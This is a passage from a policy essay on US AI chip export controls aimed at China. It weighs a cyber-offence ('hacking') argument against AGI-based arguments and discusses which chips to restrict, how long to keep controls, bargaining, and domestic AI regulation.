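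Buchanan, who advises Anthropic and other AI and cyber companies, hopes that AI will eventually favour defenders, since developers could check their code for flaws before releasing it, but he expects a substantial transition first. He thinks a lead in computing power only gives the United States time, and that the country gets "zero points" if it wastes that time. He worries that it could repeat the history of the tank, which Britain and France invented but Germany learned to use better. Chip controls don't make the Pentagon adopt AI faster or make hospitals install software updates.

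Evidence also suggests that defenders are slow. An NCSC official warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By November the agency had seen a marked rise in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers relied on cheap open models or illegal resellers of access to commercial ones, and that they exploited no new weaknesses.

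Much of the harm doesn't require a leading model, so chip controls won't prevent it. They also won't stop a PLA unit from using an American model through a reseller. The controls are more likely to help against attacks on well-defended targets, such as military networks and power companies that keep their software up to date. Those attacks should matter most to someone worried about a war with China.

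### AGI, or only frontier AI?

The hacking argument does not depend on AGI. OpenAI says a model reaches its "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. A model could do that and still be useless at running a company or looking after a child. OpenAI has given GPT-6.2 Astra this rating, and the UK institute says its results support the rating.

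The argument does need frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models, to keep improving. If progress stopped tomorrow, Chinese developers would probably catch up within a year or two even with fewer chips, and the controls would have achieved only that one delay. While progress continues, each year's models can find flaws that the previous year's missed, so a country that is behind stays at a disadvantage.

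How much weight the hacking argument deserves depends on why someone doubts AGI. People who think AI will keep getting better at programming and hacking, but will never match humans at nearly everything, can accept it in full. Those who expect progress to stall soon should give it little weight.

Someone with no view on AGI can look at the recent record. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's earlier test, an attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra beat a hardened network every time. For now, the argument depends only on some further improvement over the next year or two, which seems reasonable to expect. That forecast is much more modest than Amodei's.

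The hacking argument is probably the best version of the hawks' case that doesn't rely on AGI. It assumes that having fewer chips makes Chinese models worse at hacking, a link that is weaker than the hawks usually admit. Kimi K3's poor results on cyber tasks are consistent with that assumption, but one model's results can't show that a chip shortage caused them.

### Which chips to restrict

People who accept different versions of the case should want different rules. Someone worried about particular military uses needs to limit whatever those uses require, such as double precision for weapons simulation or memory bandwidth for running models, and to catch orders for eight or 16 chips. Amodei can ignore orders that small, but he wanted to ban even the H20 because a million weaker chips add up to a lot of computing power. The Chip Security Act would mainly catch large shipments, so it suits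 his argument and the hacking argument better than the ordinary military one.

Preventing military use and preserving a lead should also require different limits on old chips. A chip that can guide a drone today will still be able to guide one in 2030, so a limit meant to prevent that use should never rise, while a limit meant to preserve a lead can rise as American chips improve. Trump's policy of allowing exports of the H200 once Nvidia had something better looks a lot like the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected.

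By contrast, according to Khawam, the version of the AI OVERWATCH Act that the House committee approved in January would require BIS to refuse a licence for any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that met the bill's lower performance thresholds, though BIS could still consider the older H200. Nvidia therefore could not get a licence for a new chip designed to fall just under the ban on its best products.

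### How long to keep the controls

Amodei thinks the next few years matter most, and Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. If AGI had not arrived by 2030, people who supported the controls because they expected it soon would have to lower their estimate of p or choose a later date.

A supporter who cares about the PLA's ordinary uses of AI has no such deadline and should want the controls for as long as they do more good than harm each year. That could be decades, or much less if Huawei soon solves its memory problem. A supporter who relies on the hacking argument should want Congress to review the controls every year or two, because the argument depends on whether models are still improving and Chinese developers are still behind.

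### Whether to trade them away

In the invented example with a large military benefit, the controls are worth a net $3 billion a year. A supporter who accepts those numbers should be willing to trade the controls for anything worth more, perhaps a reliable supply of rare earths. But someone who thinks the controls might decide who leads in AGI would refuse almost any ordinary concession.

Khawam notes that the United States long held that national security controls were not negotiable, and that the administration's reversals in 2025 turned them into a tool of trade policy. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, adds that hardware controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. If Beijing learns that it can get the controls lifted by threatening American factories, it has a reason to make more threats.

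Some people who expect AGI would happily give up chip controls in return for an agreement on mutually verifiable limits on dangerous AI systems, because an accident in either country could harm both. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety but thinks they will go best while the United States has a large lead. People who don't expect AGI have less reason to want such an agreement, though they might still welcome one on hacking.

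### AI regulation at home

The ordinary military case implies nothing about American AI companies. As Warren told the Senate, people can disagree about regulating AI and still agree about the Chinese military.

The AGI-based case is much harder to separate from domestic policy. Amodei argued in January 2026 for chip controls alongside research on safe AI and rules requiring companies to be transparent about their models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. Anthropic reasons that companies in a close race will release models too quickly and governments will hesitate to regulate them, so a bigger lead allows more caution. That is plausible, but a government that thinks the race will decide everything may not want to slow down even when it is well ahead.

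The hacking argument also supports restricting access to American models. If a model that can break into a hardened network is a weapon, it makes little sense to restrict the chips China could use to build one while letting anyone rent or download the American version. The Commerce Department seems to have reached a similar view. By June 2026 it had sent Anthropic a private letter restricting foreign access to one of the company's models. McGuire said on ChinaTalk that the letter covered foreign citizens inside the United States as well as users abroad.
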